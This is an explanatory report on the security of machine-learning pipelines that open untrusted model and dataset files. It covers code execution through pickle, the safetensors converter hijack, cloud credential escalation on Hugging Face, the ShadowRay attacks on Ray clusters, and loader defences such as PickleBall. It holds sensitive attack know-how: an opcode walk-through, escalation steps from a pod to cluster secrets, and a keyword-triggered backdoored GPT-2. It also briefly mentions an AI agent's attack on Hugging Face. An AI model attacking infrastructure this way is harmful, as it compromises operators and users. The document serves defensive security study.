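# Security of machine-learning training and conversion pipelines that run untrusted files

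## What does a pipeline do with a file it is given?

A machine-learning pipeline is a series of programs that take a model or dataset from storage to use. They check files, convert them between formats, load them into memory, train on them and save the results. A model is stored as a small collection of files. The largest holds the weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training has adjusted. A configuration file records facts such as the number of layers in the network. A model that works on text also has a tokenizer file, which lists the fragments that software splits text into before the model processes it. Some models come with their own Python code.

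Training a large model from scratch is expensive, so engineers often start with one that somebody else has published on a public model hub. The largest hub, Hugging Face, hosted more than 1.8 million models when *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied the security of its files. Almost anyone can upload to such a hub, and the hub's own programs open much of what is uploaded. Most of these uploads are untrusted files, meaning models, datasets or configuration files whose authors the operator (the organisation that runs those programs) has no reason to trust.

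### One upload, from the hub to a training run

Suppose a stranger publishes a small model that sorts film reviews into favourable and unfavourable, along with the reviews used to train it. On Hugging Face's hosting site, the Hub, the model and the dataset go into separate repositories, which are folders with a recorded history of changes. The uploader logs in with their own credentials, and the platform stores the files' bytes with little interpretation.

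The Hub then scans every file at each commit, or saved set of changes. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, a verdict can take a few minutes, during which the file has neither an "ok" nor an "infected" badge. Hugging Face's older *Pickle Scanning* describes two scans. The first uses ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program, which does not catch exploits in pickle, Python's built-in storage format. Pickle files are instructions for a small virtual machine and can call functions, so the second scan reads the instructions without running them, lists the functions the file would import, and highlights the suspicious ones. Hugging Face warns users that this method is "not 100% foolproof" and that it maintains its lists of safe and unsafe imports on a best-effort basis. The security company JFrog also scans model files, and the Hub shows its results, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party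 scanner*. All of these scanners are themselves programs that parse untrusted files before anyone else has examined them.

The dataset then gets a preview, a table of rows on its web page. To produce the table, workers take jobs from a queue one at a time. A worker is a process, usually in a container, that opens the file and does what the job requires. Hugging Face's *Server infrastructure* describes three jobs. The first lists the dataset's parts, such as training and test data, and creates a further job for each. The second fetches the first 100 rows. The third downloads the dataset, converts it to Parquet, a column-by-column format that suits fast queries, and publishes the result on the Hub. For datasets not already in Parquet, the automatic conversion covers the first 5 GB, according to Hugging Face's *Data Studio*. The converted files go to a separate branch of the same repository,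 according to Hugging Face's *List Parquet files*.

Nobody has to request any of this for the film reviews, but the uploader can influence it. The viewer uses a block of settings at the top of the repository's README.md, a file that looks like documentation for people, to determine which files to read and which part of the dataset each belongs to. Some dataset repositories have also included a loading script, a Python file with its own method of reading the raw data. A worker that uses such a script runs the uploader's code. The workers act with the platform's authority throughout, and they need enough of it to read repositories, store results in a database and publish files.

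Hugging Face also offered a service to convert existing model weights to safetensors, a format it developed as a safer alternative to pickle. A safetensors file stores a short header and raw arrays of numbers, and the format has no instruction to run anything. *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face*, by the security company HiddenLayer, describes how the service worked at the time. A user typed the name of a repository, which they did not have to own, into a web page. The service looked there for a file named `pytorch_model.bin`, opened it with `torch.load`, the PyTorch library's ordinary loading function, and wrote the numbers out again as safetensors. A bot account named SFconvertbot then opened a pull request, a proposed change that the repository's owner could accept or refuse. The service used the bot's authority, which allowed it to propose changes to any repository on the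 site.

Every program so far has run with the platform's permissions. When somebody downloads the review model to use it on new text (inference), the loading program runs with that person's permissions, on a laptop or a company server. If a hosted service runs the model instead, the loading program runs with the host's permissions.

In Hugging Face's Transformers library, one function call loads a model. The configuration file determines which class, or piece of library code, builds the network. The library creates the network with random weights, then replaces them with the trained weights from the repository. It reads the trained weights from safetensors files where those exist, according to Hugging Face's *Loading models*; the traditional alternative is pickle. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found pickle models in about 44.9% of repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month.

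A model with an unusual design may need code that the library lacks. The repository can then supply Python files, known as remote code, which run on the user's machine when the model loads. Transformers runs these files only if the user sets `trust_remote_code`, which is off by default. Hugging Face advises users to set it only for repositories they trust and whose code they have read. It also recommends specifying an exact commit, since the author could change the code later.

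Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on new examples, loads nearly all of these files into one program. The weights, configuration and tokenizer may come from one stranger and the dataset from another, while the program runs with the permissions of the engineer who started it. It often has access to private data and to the storage where the company keeps its finished models, neither of which a scanner needs.

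A training run can last for weeks, so the program regularly saves a checkpoint, a snapshot from which it can resume after a crash. (Engineers also use the word for any published set of weights.) Transformers splits weights above 50 GB into several files and writes an index that maps each parameter's name to its file. A full checkpoint also contains the running state of the training algorithm, which PyTorch programs commonly store with pickle. When the program resumes, it opens all these files with the same authority as before. A checkpoint may have come from a colleague's download or a shared disk, though operators tend to regard it as their own work, and often it is. Anyone who can write to the folder can choose what the next run loads.

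### Trusted-execution surfaces and confused deputies

A trusted-execution surface is any point where the operator's own code, running with the operator's permissions, handles outside input. "Trusted" refers to the code, since the input may come from anybody. The loader, the scanner and the program that reads settings out of a README are all such surfaces. Every service that accepts uploads has some, and they become a problem when the input can change what the code does.

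A "trusted execution environment" is a hardware enclave, a sealed region of a processor and its memory that shields a computation from other software on the machine, including the operating system. It does not protect the computation from a file that the computation itself opens, so a loader inside an enclave would still run the code in a hostile pickle file.

One way these surfaces can fail is known as the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its authority on behalf of someone who has none, because that person controls part of its input. The programmer Norm Hardy introduced the term in 1988 with the example of a compiler that had permission to write to a protected directory. A user without that permission named a billing file in the directory as the compiler's output file, and the compiler overwrote it. A dataset worker can fail in the same way when it reads. In July 2026, a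 data file caused a Hugging Face worker to return the contents of the worker's own local files, according to Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

The safetensors converter had a more serious version of the problem. HiddenLayer submitted a PyTorch file containing harmless code to the live service. The code ran and could send a web request to an outside server. HiddenLayer could tell from the service's source code that the bot's credentials were in the same container, so an attacker could have read them, sent them out and proposed changes to any repository under an official name. The company stopped before taking them. The converter had a check that refused the result if the old and new files differed in size by more than 1%. But the check ran after the file was loaded, when the file's code was already running and could replace the check with a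 function that didn't compare sizes.

Hardy's compiler ran its own instructions on the wrong target, whereas the converter ran the attacker's instructions. A programmer can fix the compiler by making it check names and paths against the user's permissions. Once foreign code is running inside a process, such checks do little, and security depends on the authority that the process holds.

Least privilege means giving each program only the access its task needs. The converter needed only to read one repository and propose a change to it, but the bot's token worked across the site. A token limited to those two actions would have been of little use to an attacker who had uploaded the repository. Least privilege does not stop a file from running code, and it is awkward to apply to a service that handles everyone's files, because the service as a whole needs broad access even though no single job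 does. An operator can solve this by issuing separate credentials for each job, but then has a more complex system to maintain.

### Where a worker runs and what it holds

A worker's authority depends on the infrastructure around it. The worker that converts the film reviews to Parquet, for example, runs in a container, a group of processes to which the operating system gives a separate view of files and network. Containers on the same machine normally share its kernel, the core of the operating system. Many companies manage their containers with Kubernetes, a system for running them across large numbers of machines. Its smallest unit is the pod, which Kubernetes' *Pods* defines as one or more containers that share a network address and, if the operator wants, storage. Each pod runs on a node, a single physical or virtual machine. Kubernetes' *Cluster Architecture* describes a cluster as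 a set of nodes together with a control plane, the software that makes decisions for the whole cluster, such as which node each pod runs on.

The film-review worker needs a password for the results database and an access token for publishing on the Hub. An access token is a string that a service accepts as proof of identity, so anyone with a copy can act as its owner until it expires or someone revokes it. Operators often pass such secrets to a program as environment variables, which are named values that a process receives when it starts. Environment variables are convenient because any code in the process can read them, including code that arrived in a file.

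The pod usually has its own identity as well. By default, Kubernetes gives every pod a token for a service account, which is an account for software instead of a person. If the operator has not chosen an account, the pod gets the default one for its part of the cluster. Kubernetes' *Service Accounts* notes that this default account has almost no permissions until an administrator adds some. Since version 1.22, the token has also been short-lived and renewed automatically, while earlier versions supplied one that did not expire. Operators can stop Kubernetes from supplying the token, and this does not affect a worker that never needs to communicate with Kubernetes.

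Software on a cloud machine can also get credentials from a metadata service, an address inside the machine that gives temporary credentials to whatever can reach it. This spares programmers from writing passwords into their code. On AWS, Amazon's cloud platform, the address is 169.254.169.254, and only software on the machine can connect to it. Pods run on the machine too, and by default they can reach the address, as the Linux company SUSE warns in *Kubernetes Security Best Practices*. The credentials they get there are the node's. A node needs permissions that a converter does not, such as permission to attach network interfaces, and AWS's *Restrict the use of host networking and block access to instance metadata* recommends that pods not inherit those permissions.

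If a file takes control of the film-review worker, it may gain access to the database password, the publishing token, the service account and the node's cloud credentials, even though the worker's only job was to rewrite a table. Using such access to enter other machines is called lateral movement. The July 2026 intruder moved from a dataset worker to its node and then to several clusters, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

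### Four ways a file can do harm

A file does nothing until a program opens it. A hostile one can then cause damage in four ways:

- It is a program: the format or the repository contains instructions, and opening the file runs them.
- It corrupts the parser's memory: a malformed value triggers a bug in the code that reads the format, which can let the attacker take over the process.
- It makes the parser read or fetch something else: a path or address in the file leads to a local secret or an internal server.
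- It steers a later interpreter: the file loads as ordinary text, and another program then evaluates part of that text as a template, a query or a command.

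## Why are these services worth attacking?

If someone loads a hostile model on a laptop, the attacker gets that laptop. The same file can be worth far more on a shared service, because the service routinely opens files from strangers, holds credentials that reach well beyond any one job, and produces output that many people rely on. Between 2023 and 2025, researchers and criminals got into several machine-learning services with some or all of these properties. In every case the input was a program, so the intruders did not need to find a bug in a parser.

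### The Safetensors conversion bot

The converter was vulnerable because it had to open pickle files to copy out their weights, even though Hugging Face wanted its users to stop opening such files. HiddenLayer reported in February 2024 that code in a pickle file could read the bot's site-wide token, which the converter kept in an environment variable.

The bot's name mattered as much as its access because a pull request from SFconvertbot looked like a security upgrade from the platform itself, and owners often accepted it. The owners of one Google image model, which had 3.8 million downloads in the previous month, had accepted only the bot's pull request and had rejected another that would have changed the README. HiddenLayer also looked at 20 of the most downloaded models from Google and Microsoft. Those whose owners had accepted the bot's changes had a combined 16.3 million downloads in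 a month. By then the bot had made 42,657 contributions across the site. HiddenLayer found no sign that anyone had tampered with the Google model, and said only that the service might have been misused earlier.

An owner had little chance of spotting a bad conversion. A reviewer can read a changed line of code, but a weights file is a huge block of numbers. Only a program can compare it with the original pickle file, and that program would have to open the pickle file too.

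Users could also load the bot's files without the repository owner accepting them. Hugging Face's *Make using safetensors files automated* describes a change to the Transformers library for users who request safetensors weights from a repository that has none. The library looks for an open pull request with those weights and loads them from there. If there is none, it calls the conversion service to create one and waits for the result. An attacker's safetensors file could not run code on the user's machine, but it could contain a different model from the one the user wanted.

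Besides stealing the token, an attacker could have replaced the function that writes the safetensors file and so altered every model converted afterwards. HiddenLayer built an imitation of the service on the same hosting platform and used one request to replace a function in the running program. The replacement was still there after a page refresh. HiddenLayer did not try this on the live service, so the evidence for it is weaker than for the code execution. An attacker with lasting access could also have stolen tokens from users, who had to supply their own to convert a private repository. With a user's token, the attacker could have read all the private models and datasets open to that person.

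#### An earlier warning

Auditors had described the weakness eleven months before. In March 2023 the research group EleutherAI hired the security company Trail of Bits to examine the safetensors library, and two consultants spent a week on it. *Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) reported ten findings, most of them about the library and the file format. Finding 8 was that the conversion script could run arbitrary code, because it called `torch.load` without restricting what a pickle file could do. In the report's example, an attacker uploads a malicious model to the Hub, and the attacker's code runs there when the script converts the model.

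The auditors rated this attack as easy but left its severity "undetermined". They did not know whether Hugging Face ran the script on the Hub or, if it did, what protections were in place. They recommended adding a warning to the documentation and, in the longer term, either adding a restricted loading mode or removing the script.

Hugging Face added a warning and a confirmation prompt, and in April 2023 the auditors marked the finding as resolved. The prompt made some sense for an engineer running the script from a command line, whose own machine was at risk. But the hosted service, which took requests through a web page, ran the same loading code on Hugging Face's machine. The person requesting the conversion risked nothing and might be the attacker.

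The service's earlier code, as published by Hugging Face, passed the file to `torch.load` with no restriction. The current code sets `weights_only=True`, which limits the loader to approved types and functions. The service still has to read pickle, but it no longer follows every instruction in the file. The bot has remained active, and a later copy of its Hugging Face profile page, *Safetensors convertbot*, shows an activity count of 51,307.

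Hugging Face made a similar change to its software for running language models, which could also convert pickle weights when it found no safetensors file. From version 2.0, the software converts them only if the operator passes the `--trust-remote-code` option. This safer default inconveniences some legitimate users. The forum thread *LORA Adapated Deepseek R1 not working with inference endpoints* includes a log with the new warning, from a user whose model had stopped loading.

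### Wiz's route through the inference service

The converter held one powerful token, but in 2024 the cloud security company Wiz showed that a malicious model could also collect credentials from the machines around it. Its researchers started with Hugging Face's Inference API, which let people try a model without installing anything. Hugging Face's scanners could label a pickle file as dangerous, but the service would still run it because much of the community depended on the format.

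The researchers modified a copy of GPT-2, a small public language model, so that loading it opened a reverse shell, a connection back to the attacker's machine through which the attacker can run commands. They uploaded it as a private model and requested a prediction, which made the service load the file and open the shell. For convenience, they then made a version that responded to ordinary questions as GPT-2 would but ran a command whenever a question contained a chosen keyword.

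Their code was now running in a pod on EKS, Amazon's managed version of Kubernetes. They went on as follows:

1. They queried the metadata service from inside the pod and received the node's cloud credentials.
2. They tried to exchange these for a Kubernetes token, which requires the name of the cluster. Several guesses failed.
3. They noticed that the node's credentials also allowed them to list the account's machines, and a tag on those machines contained the name.
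4. With the name they obtained a token that carried the node's role in the cluster, which let them list its pods and read secrets.

After the model had loaded, the researchers relied on settings that were common or the default on EKS. No victim had to download anything, because the attacker uploaded the model and requested the prediction. The July 2026 intruder at Hugging Face later took a similar path.

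Wiz obtained secrets that made lateral movement possible and concluded that it could have gained cross-tenant access, meaning access to the data of other customers on a shared service. It does not describe opening another customer's model, so cross-tenant access is an inference, though a reasonable one when many customers' models run in the same cluster.

#### Application builds and the shared registry

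A separate route began with Spaces, the Hugging Face service that hosts users' applications. A user supplies a Dockerfile, which lists instructions for building a container image, the packaged files from which a container starts. Some instructions run while the platform builds the image, and others run when the application starts.

Wiz first put its code in the start-up instruction, where it ran in a restrictive, well-isolated environment. It then moved the code to a build instruction. The build machine was connected to an internal registry that stored finished images, including those of other customers. The registry did not limit each build to its own images, so Wiz could have downloaded or overwritten any of them. An attacker could have replaced a customer's application with a modified copy, which the platform would then have served to the customer's users.

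Hugging Face put stronger isolation around running users' applications than around building them. The build step also ran untrusted code, and it needed write access to a resource that the whole platform used. In both this service and the safetensors converter, the step that prepared files for other people had more authority than the step that ran them.

#### Hugging Face's reply

Hugging Face said it had resolved all the issues related to the exploit, and it hired Wiz to monitor its cloud configuration and look for vulnerabilities. It also defended its continued support for pickle. It had chosen a middle ground "for now" between banning the format and doing nothing, with warnings, scanning, promotion of safetensors, and stronger separation of the areas where models run. Hugging Face called the policy a burden on its engineers and did not rule out dropping pickle later. It complained that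 other open-source projects and large technology and security companies had contributed little to a solution.

The argument for warning users about pickle files instead of banning them is that many are harmless experiments, and a ban would break them all. But a warning protects only people who can choose not to open the file. An inference service that loads whatever its customers upload will open the file regardless, so its safety depends on how well it isolates the file. Wiz's research had just found faults in that isolation.

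### Ray clusters and the ShadowRay campaigns

Criminals found an easier target in Ray, which they could attack without preparing a model. Ray is an open-source framework that spreads Python programs across a cluster of machines, and companies use it to process data, train models and run them. It had more than 237 million downloads when it joined the PyTorch Foundation, according to the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Welcomes Ray to Deliver a Unified Open Source AI Compute*. Ray accepts jobs over the network through an interface alongside its dashboard, a web page for watching the cluster. For years, this interface did not check who sent a job. Google Cloud explained to customers that anyone who could send a request to the cluster's head machine could make Ray run any code.

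In late 2023, security researchers reported five vulnerabilities in Ray. Its developer, Anyscale, fixed four but disputed the fifth, the lack of authentication (CVE-2023-48022).

Anyscale argued in *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) that Ray is designed to run arbitrary code on remote machines, so anyone who can send it a request can already run code without exploiting a bug. The company therefore placed the security boundary outside the cluster and said operators must keep untrusted machines from reaching it. Anyscale had avoided adding authentication for fear that users would trust it too much and neglect network security, but promised to add it as an extra layer.

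Oligo Security, which discovered the attacks and named them ShadowRay, reported that ready-made deployment files often made the dashboard listen on every network interface, as did the official guide for running Ray on Kubernetes. Industry experts Oligo consulted had not heard of the job interface. The dispute also left users of many scanning tools without a warning, because those tools ignore flaws labeled "disputed".

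#### Two waves of attacks

The oldest attack that Oligo found dates from 5 September 2023, before Anyscale published its position. By March 2024 Oligo had found hundreds of compromised clusters, in fields including education, medicine and video analytics. Most already contained cryptocurrency miners or reverse shells. Anyscale responded with a tool that lets operators check whether their clusters are open to the internet.

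The second wave was larger and more automated. In *ShadowRay 2.0*, also written for Oligo, Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) counted more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, up from a few thousand during the first campaign. These were possible targets, and some were decoys set up by researchers. The attackers sent test jobs to many addresses and waited to see which servers contacted them. Once inside a cluster, they used Ray's own scheduler to copy their program to every machine. Compromised clusters then searched for others, so the attack spread by itself.

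The attackers kept their programs on the code-hosting site GitLab, and infected machines fetched updates from it every 15 minutes. GitLab removed their account on 5 November 2025, and five days later the group was working from GitHub. When GitHub blocked that account on 17 November, the attackers opened another within two hours. Comments in their code suggested that a language model had written much of it.

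Most of the public detail on both campaigns comes from Oligo, which sells protection against such attacks. MITRE's *ShadowRay*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of attack methods, cites security researchers for the claim that the first campaign was the earliest known attack on AI workloads through AI infrastructure. SecurityWeek's *Two-Year-Old Ray AI Framework Flaw Exploited in Ongoing Campaign* attributes its account of the second campaign to Oligo.

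#### Is it a flaw or a feature?

A later vulnerability gave another reason to doubt Anyscale's argument. Even if a developer runs Ray on a laptop that nobody can reach from the internet, a malicious web page open in the developer's browser could send Ray a job, because the browser is on the same laptop. GitHub's *GHSA-Q279-JHRF-CC6V* (2025) describes this attack through Firefox and Safari and attributes it to the "longstanding decision" not to require authentication. Ray was designed to reject browsers based on the text they send to identify themselves, but a browser can change that text. According to *U.S. CISA adds a Ray-Project Ray flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* (Paganini, 2026), the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited in August 2026.

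Ray's developers have since partly addressed their critics' concerns. *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* (Saglam, 2025) announced an option, added in version 2.52, to require a shared secret with every request. According to Ray's documentation, version 2.59 turns this on by default for local clusters, and version 2.61 does so for all clusters. The official record, NVD's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail*, still has the "disputed" label.

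Anyscale was right that authentication solves only part of the problem. The token shows that a job comes from someone who knows the secret, but it does not limit what the job can do. Ray's *Security* tells operators to run only trusted code and to use separate clusters for work that needs isolation, because Ray does not isolate jobs on the same cluster from each other. Ray also uses a serialization format related to pickle to pass Python objects between machines. If an engineer submits an authenticated job that loads a pickle model from a stranger, any code the stranger put in the model still runs on the cluster.

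### What attackers gain

The criminals took what they could use, but the researchers stopped once they had shown what was possible. The table distinguishes what each group did from what its access would have allowed.

| Target | Intruder | What the intruder did | What else was within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversion service | Researchers (HiddenLayer) | Ran harmless code and sent a web request to an outside server | The bot's token, users' tokens, the contents of later conversions |
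| Inference service | Researchers (Wiz) | Took the node's credentials and read cluster secrets | Other customers' private models |
| Application builds | Researchers (Wiz) | Ran code during a build and found a registry open to changes | Other customers' applications |
| Ray clusters, first wave | Criminals | Mined cryptocurrency and copied password hashes | Databases, cloud accounts, models in training |
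| Ray clusters, second wave | Criminals | Mined cryptocurrency, took database credentials, attacked other sites | Source code, private models and datasets |

Computing power is the easiest of these gains to turn into money. Oligo noted in 2024 that renting a single GPU machine from Amazon could cost up to $858,480 a year. It estimated that the machines at risk were worth almost a billion dollars, though this is the value of the equipment, not the attackers' income. In the second wave, one compromised cluster would have cost more than $3 million a year to rent. The attackers used only about 60% of the processors on some machines and hid their GPU use, so Ray's dashboard showed the GPUs as idle.

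Credentials stored on these machines can give an intruder access to other systems. On machines from the first wave, Oligo found credentials for OpenAI, the payment company Stripe, the messaging service Slack and several cloud providers. It also found Hugging Face tokens that would have allowed an attacker to overwrite a company's published models. Job histories show that the attackers copied password hashes, but for most of the other credentials Oligo showed only that they were exposed. Firmer evidence of theft comes from 2025, when Lumelsky and Elbaz reported that attackers had taken credentials with full administrative access to a database behind a working application.

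Private weights and data are often a company's most valuable property, and a training cluster needs access to both. One server in the second wave was connected to a network drive with a 240 GB compressed archive of source code, models and datasets, which Lumelsky and Elbaz describe as several years of the company's work. They show that the intruders could reach the archive, but not that anyone copied it.

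Attackers could do the most widespread damage by altering what others download, though the evidence for this comes only from researchers. HiddenLayer used a malicious model to make the live converter open a pull request in one of HiddenLayer's own repositories, and Wiz could write to the shared registry. Oligo warned that intruders on a Ray cluster could tamper with a model during training, but it reported no case in which they had. Such changes would also be harder to notice than mining, which uses processors that someone is paying for. A backdoored model can keep giving normal answers, as Wiz's altered copy of GPT-2 did until it received the keyword.

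## How does loading a model file run code, and can a loader or scanner stop it?

Hugging Face's safetensors converter and its inference service both ran hostile code because they loaded a pickle file normally. Python's documentation warns programmers never to unpickle untrusted data, but model hubs exist so that strangers can share files. Developers have tried two defences that would let people keep using the format. A restricted loader limits what a file can call while it loads, and a scanner, such as the one on the Hub, checks the file beforehand.

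### The pickle machine

Pickle saves Python objects to a file and rebuilds them later. The file can hold a number or text directly, but rebuilding other objects may require calling a function. For example, a tensor, the array of numbers that holds part of a model's weights, may need a function that reads those numbers from a separate file. Programmers can specify the function by giving the object's class, or type, a method named `__reduce__`, which returns the function and its arguments. When Python saves the object, it writes the function's name and arguments into the pickle file. When Python loads the file, it imports that function and calls it with those arguments. The format does not limit which function this can be.

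The instructions in a pickle file are called opcodes. *PICKLEFUZZER* (Applegate and Kellas, 2026) describes three storage areas in the virtual machine that runs them. The main one is the stack, where instructions add and remove values at the top. About half of all opcodes only add a value. A metastack divides the stack into sections, and a memo stores values that the file uses more than once. The machine has no loops or branches, so it runs each instruction once, in order, and then returns the object on top of the stack.

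An attack relies mainly on two opcodes. GLOBAL contains the names of a module and an item in it, such as a function. The machine imports the item and puts it on the stack. REDUCE takes a function and its arguments off the stack, calls the function and puts the result back. The six instructions below make Python print "hello". The top of the stack is on the right.

| Step | Opcode | What the machine does | Stack afterwards |
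|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GLOBAL `builtins print` | Imports Python's `print` function | `print` |
| 2 | MARK | Places a marker | `print`, marker |
| 3 | UNICODE `hello` | Adds a piece of text | `print`, marker, `"hello"` |
| 4 | TUPLE | Gathers everything above the marker into one group of arguments | `print`, `("hello",)` |
| 5 | REDUCE | Calls `print` with those arguments, and "hello" appears on the screen | `None` |
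| 6 | STOP | Returns the top item to the program that opened the file | empty |

`print` returns `None`, Python's value for "nothing". A program that expected a model would probably fail when it received `None`, but by then the word would already be on the screen. An attacker would choose a more powerful function in step 1 and could keep the rest of the file's structure the same. After the call, the file could also continue with ordinary instructions that rebuild a real model, so the user sees nothing wrong.

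According to PyTorch's *Serialization semantics*, a model file saved in the usual way is a ZIP archive in which a folder holds the raw numbers and a separate file, `data.pkl`, holds the pickle instructions for assembling them into tensors. The instructions are usually a tiny part of the archive, so most of the model's bytes never go through the pickle interpreter. Assembling tensors takes only a few functions, which makes it plausible to restrict a loader to those functions.

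### How many models still use pickle

Kellas and colleagues measured the use of pickle in popular Hugging Face repositories at ten points between January 2023 and March 2025. In the last count, 44.9% of the 16,661 repositories contained pickle models. Monthly downloads of repositories with pickle models rose from 500 million to 2.1 billion over the period.

The download figure overstates how often people open pickle files. About 1.7 billion of those monthly downloads were from repositories that also had a safetensors version, which the Transformers library loads by default. Repositories with only pickle models had more than 400 million downloads a month and included 29 of the 100 most downloaded models on the site.

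Large language models have moved away from pickle more than other models have, because their developers now usually publish safetensors files. Adapted versions of these models can still include pickle files, however. Kellas and colleagues found fine-tuned versions of Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 whose repositories included an extra pickle file with the training settings. A service that refused all pickle files in March 2025 would therefore have rejected many popular models, along with parts of some that otherwise used a safer format.

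### PyTorch's restricted loader

In November 2022, PyTorch's developers added a restricted loading mode in version 1.13, the `weights_only=True` setting that Hugging Face's converter now uses. It lets a file use only the functions and classes on an allowlist. According to the comments in PyTorch's *_weights_only_unpickler.py*, the default list includes the functions that rebuild tensors, the class for a network's parameters, and a few standard Python containers such as the ordered dictionary.

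When the loader reaches a GLOBAL instruction, it looks up the name in this list and stops with an error if the name is missing. It never imports something just because a file names it. The example file above would fail at step 1, before the text "hello" reached the stack.

From version 2.6, `torch.load` uses this mode by default. In *torch.load is being flipped to use weights_only=True by default in the nightlies*, mikaylagawarecki wrote that a state dict, which is a dictionary that matches each parameter's name to its tensor, should load as before. A file that contains a whole network object would fail, and so would many files with NumPy arrays or custom tensor types, until the user added the necessary names to the list.

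To measure how many real models this affects, Kellas and colleagues took the 1,500 most popular repositories that had only pickle models, and could examine 1,426. In 219 of these (15.4%), at least one model used a function or class outside the default list. Users downloaded those 219 repositories 79.6 million times in March 2025. Together, the 219 used only 36 functions and classes outside the list, many of them from major libraries such as NumPy and Transformers. Hugging Face's converter may therefore refuse the models that most need converting.

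#### Turning the restriction off

When a file fails to load, the user sees an error message with two suggested fixes, turning the restriction off or adding the missing names to the list. Both come with a warning to use them only if the source is trustworthy, but that may not stop a user who has already decided to try the model.

Library developers sometimes turn off PyTorch's loading restriction for their users. Flair, a text-analysis library, does this in its own loading function because its saved models need functions outside PyTorch's allowed list. One Flair model for finding names in English text has been downloaded more than a million times. Hugging Face's scanner marks some of that model's imports as suspicious. Kellas and colleagues had to read both the file's instructions and Flair's source code to establish that the model was harmless, and few users will do that for every model.

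Unsafe loading can also remain in code that nobody has revisited. Zero Day Initiative's *Hugging Face PyTorch Image Models checkpoint Deserialization of Untrusted Data* (July 2026) describes a flaw in a widely used image library that let a malicious checkpoint run code. Hugging Face fixed it in version 1.0.26. An operator who cannot inspect every library can set an environment variable that forces restricted mode on all calls to `torch.load`, including those that specify unrestricted mode. Some models will then stop loading, but the operator will find out which ones.

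Writing a new restricted loader is also risky. Applegate and Kellas cite earlier research by Huang and colleagues, who examined projects outside machine learning that had written their own restricted loaders and found that 25% of the projects had insecure ones. A common weakness let a file start from a permitted object and look up its attributes one after another until it reached something dangerous.

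### Attacks on the allowlist

PyTorch's documentation once described `weights_only=True`, a restricted mode of `torch.load`, as safe (OSV, *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6*, 2025). Zhou and Song then found a way around it, described in *Safe Harbor or Hostile Waters* (2025). The restricted mode still accepted TorchScript files, which store a model's code together with its weights so that the model can run without the original Python program. Zhou and Song exploited several vulnerabilities in PyTorch's TorchScript engine to run their own code. The mode's allowlist did not stop the attack because it governs pickle instructions, which the attack did not rely on.

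According to a summary of the pair's Black Hat talk, *Unveiling the Hidden Perils of the TorchScript Engine in PyTorch*, the engine had more than 2,000 built-in operations, two of which could write and read files. According to the same summary, the researchers confirmed the attack against Transformers and vLLM, a popular program for running language models, and some projects stayed exposed after the fix because they required an old version of PyTorch.

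OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) rates the flaw 9.3 out of 10 and lists versions 2.5.1 and earlier as affected. PyTorch's developers fixed it in 2.6.0, the same release that made the restricted mode the default. In the affected versions, only users who had turned that mode on were relying on it, while everyone else was still open to an ordinary pickle attack.

#### Memory corruption

The flaws that researchers reported in 2026 let a file use permitted instructions in ways that PyTorch's code failed to check, without needing a forbidden function. OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026), published in January, describes two of them. The loader let a file apply SETITEM, an opcode that adds an entry to a dictionary, to objects that were not dictionaries. It also failed to compare an array's declared size with the amount of data in the archive. Both mistakes could corrupt the program's memory, and the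 advisory warns that this could lead to code execution. PyTorch's developers fixed them in version 2.10.0. The advisory credits Ji'an Zhou, who had also found the TorchScript flaw.

Another researcher, Cherny of the security company Cato Networks, reported a size mismatch in December 2025. Cherny (2026), in *New Vulnerabilities in NVIDIA NeMo and Meta PyTorch Enable Full System Compromise*, explains that a file can declare a large tensor but supply very little data. PyTorch then sets aside a small area of memory but treats the tensor as if it had the larger size, so a program that uses the tensor can read or write beyond that area. The vendor closed the report as out of scope on 29 January 2026, two days after the advisory that describes a very similar error. Cherny's article presents the result as full control of the machine, but it explains only the overflow, not how an attacker could use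 it to run code.

Comparitech's newsletter *Is PyTorch's 'Safe' Loading Setting Actually Safe?* reports that speakers at Black Hat Asia 2026 used a TorchScript file to reach a memory flaw despite the restricted mode, and demonstrated the attack on a live installation of the search software OpenSearch. The newsletter does not name the affected versions, so it is weak evidence about current ones.

PyTorch's developers now describe the option more cautiously. They state in the documentation that it narrows the opportunities for running code but does not prevent denial of service, in which a file makes a program hang or crash, and that memory corruption "might still be possible". A file can also cause harm after it has loaded. In the documentation's example, a file contains two harmless-looking tensors, one of positions and one of values. If the user's program combines them into a sparse tensor,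 which stores only the non-zero entries of an array, false positions could make the program read or write outside the array.

The restricted mode still makes an attack much harder, because the attacker has to find a flaw in PyTorch instead of only needing to know the name of a useful function. An exploit for such a flaw usually stops working once the developers have fixed the flaw and the operator has installed the update. Between the discovery and the update, a service that constantly opens files from strangers may run untrusted code.

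### PickleBall's policy for each library

PyTorch's default list is the same for every model, so it rejects harmless models from libraries such as Flair. Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall to produce a separate list for each library. An engineer who loads a Flair model knows which class of object the file should produce, and Flair's source code shows what that class contains. PickleBall examines the source code without running it (static analysis) to determine which functions the file could legitimately need.

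It creates two lists. The first contains everything a file may import, and the second contains the functions it may call. Suppose a library defines a class named Model with one attribute, a Tensor, and the Tensor class has a `__reduce__` method that returns a function for reading weights. PickleBall would proceed as follows:

1. It puts Model in a queue of classes to examine.
2. Model has no `__reduce__` method, so PickleBall adds the class to the import list. It then adds Model's subclasses and the types of its attributes to the queue, which brings in Tensor.
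3. Tensor does have the method, so PickleBall adds the weight-reading function to both lists and puts the types of that function's arguments in the queue.
4. It continues until the queue is empty, and it examines each class only once.

The `print` function would be on neither list, because nothing in the library needs it to rebuild a Model.

PickleBall then enforces the lists with a modified pickle machine that replaces Python's own. The machine blocks calls to any function outside the second list. It also prevents a file from changing the internal name of an imported item, which could otherwise make a forbidden function look like a permitted one. If a file imports something outside the first list, the machine keeps loading the file but replaces the import with a stub, a placeholder that raises a security error if anything uses it. It does this because static analysis of Python can miss a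 legitimate class, and a harmless model may contain such a class without ever using it.

#### Results

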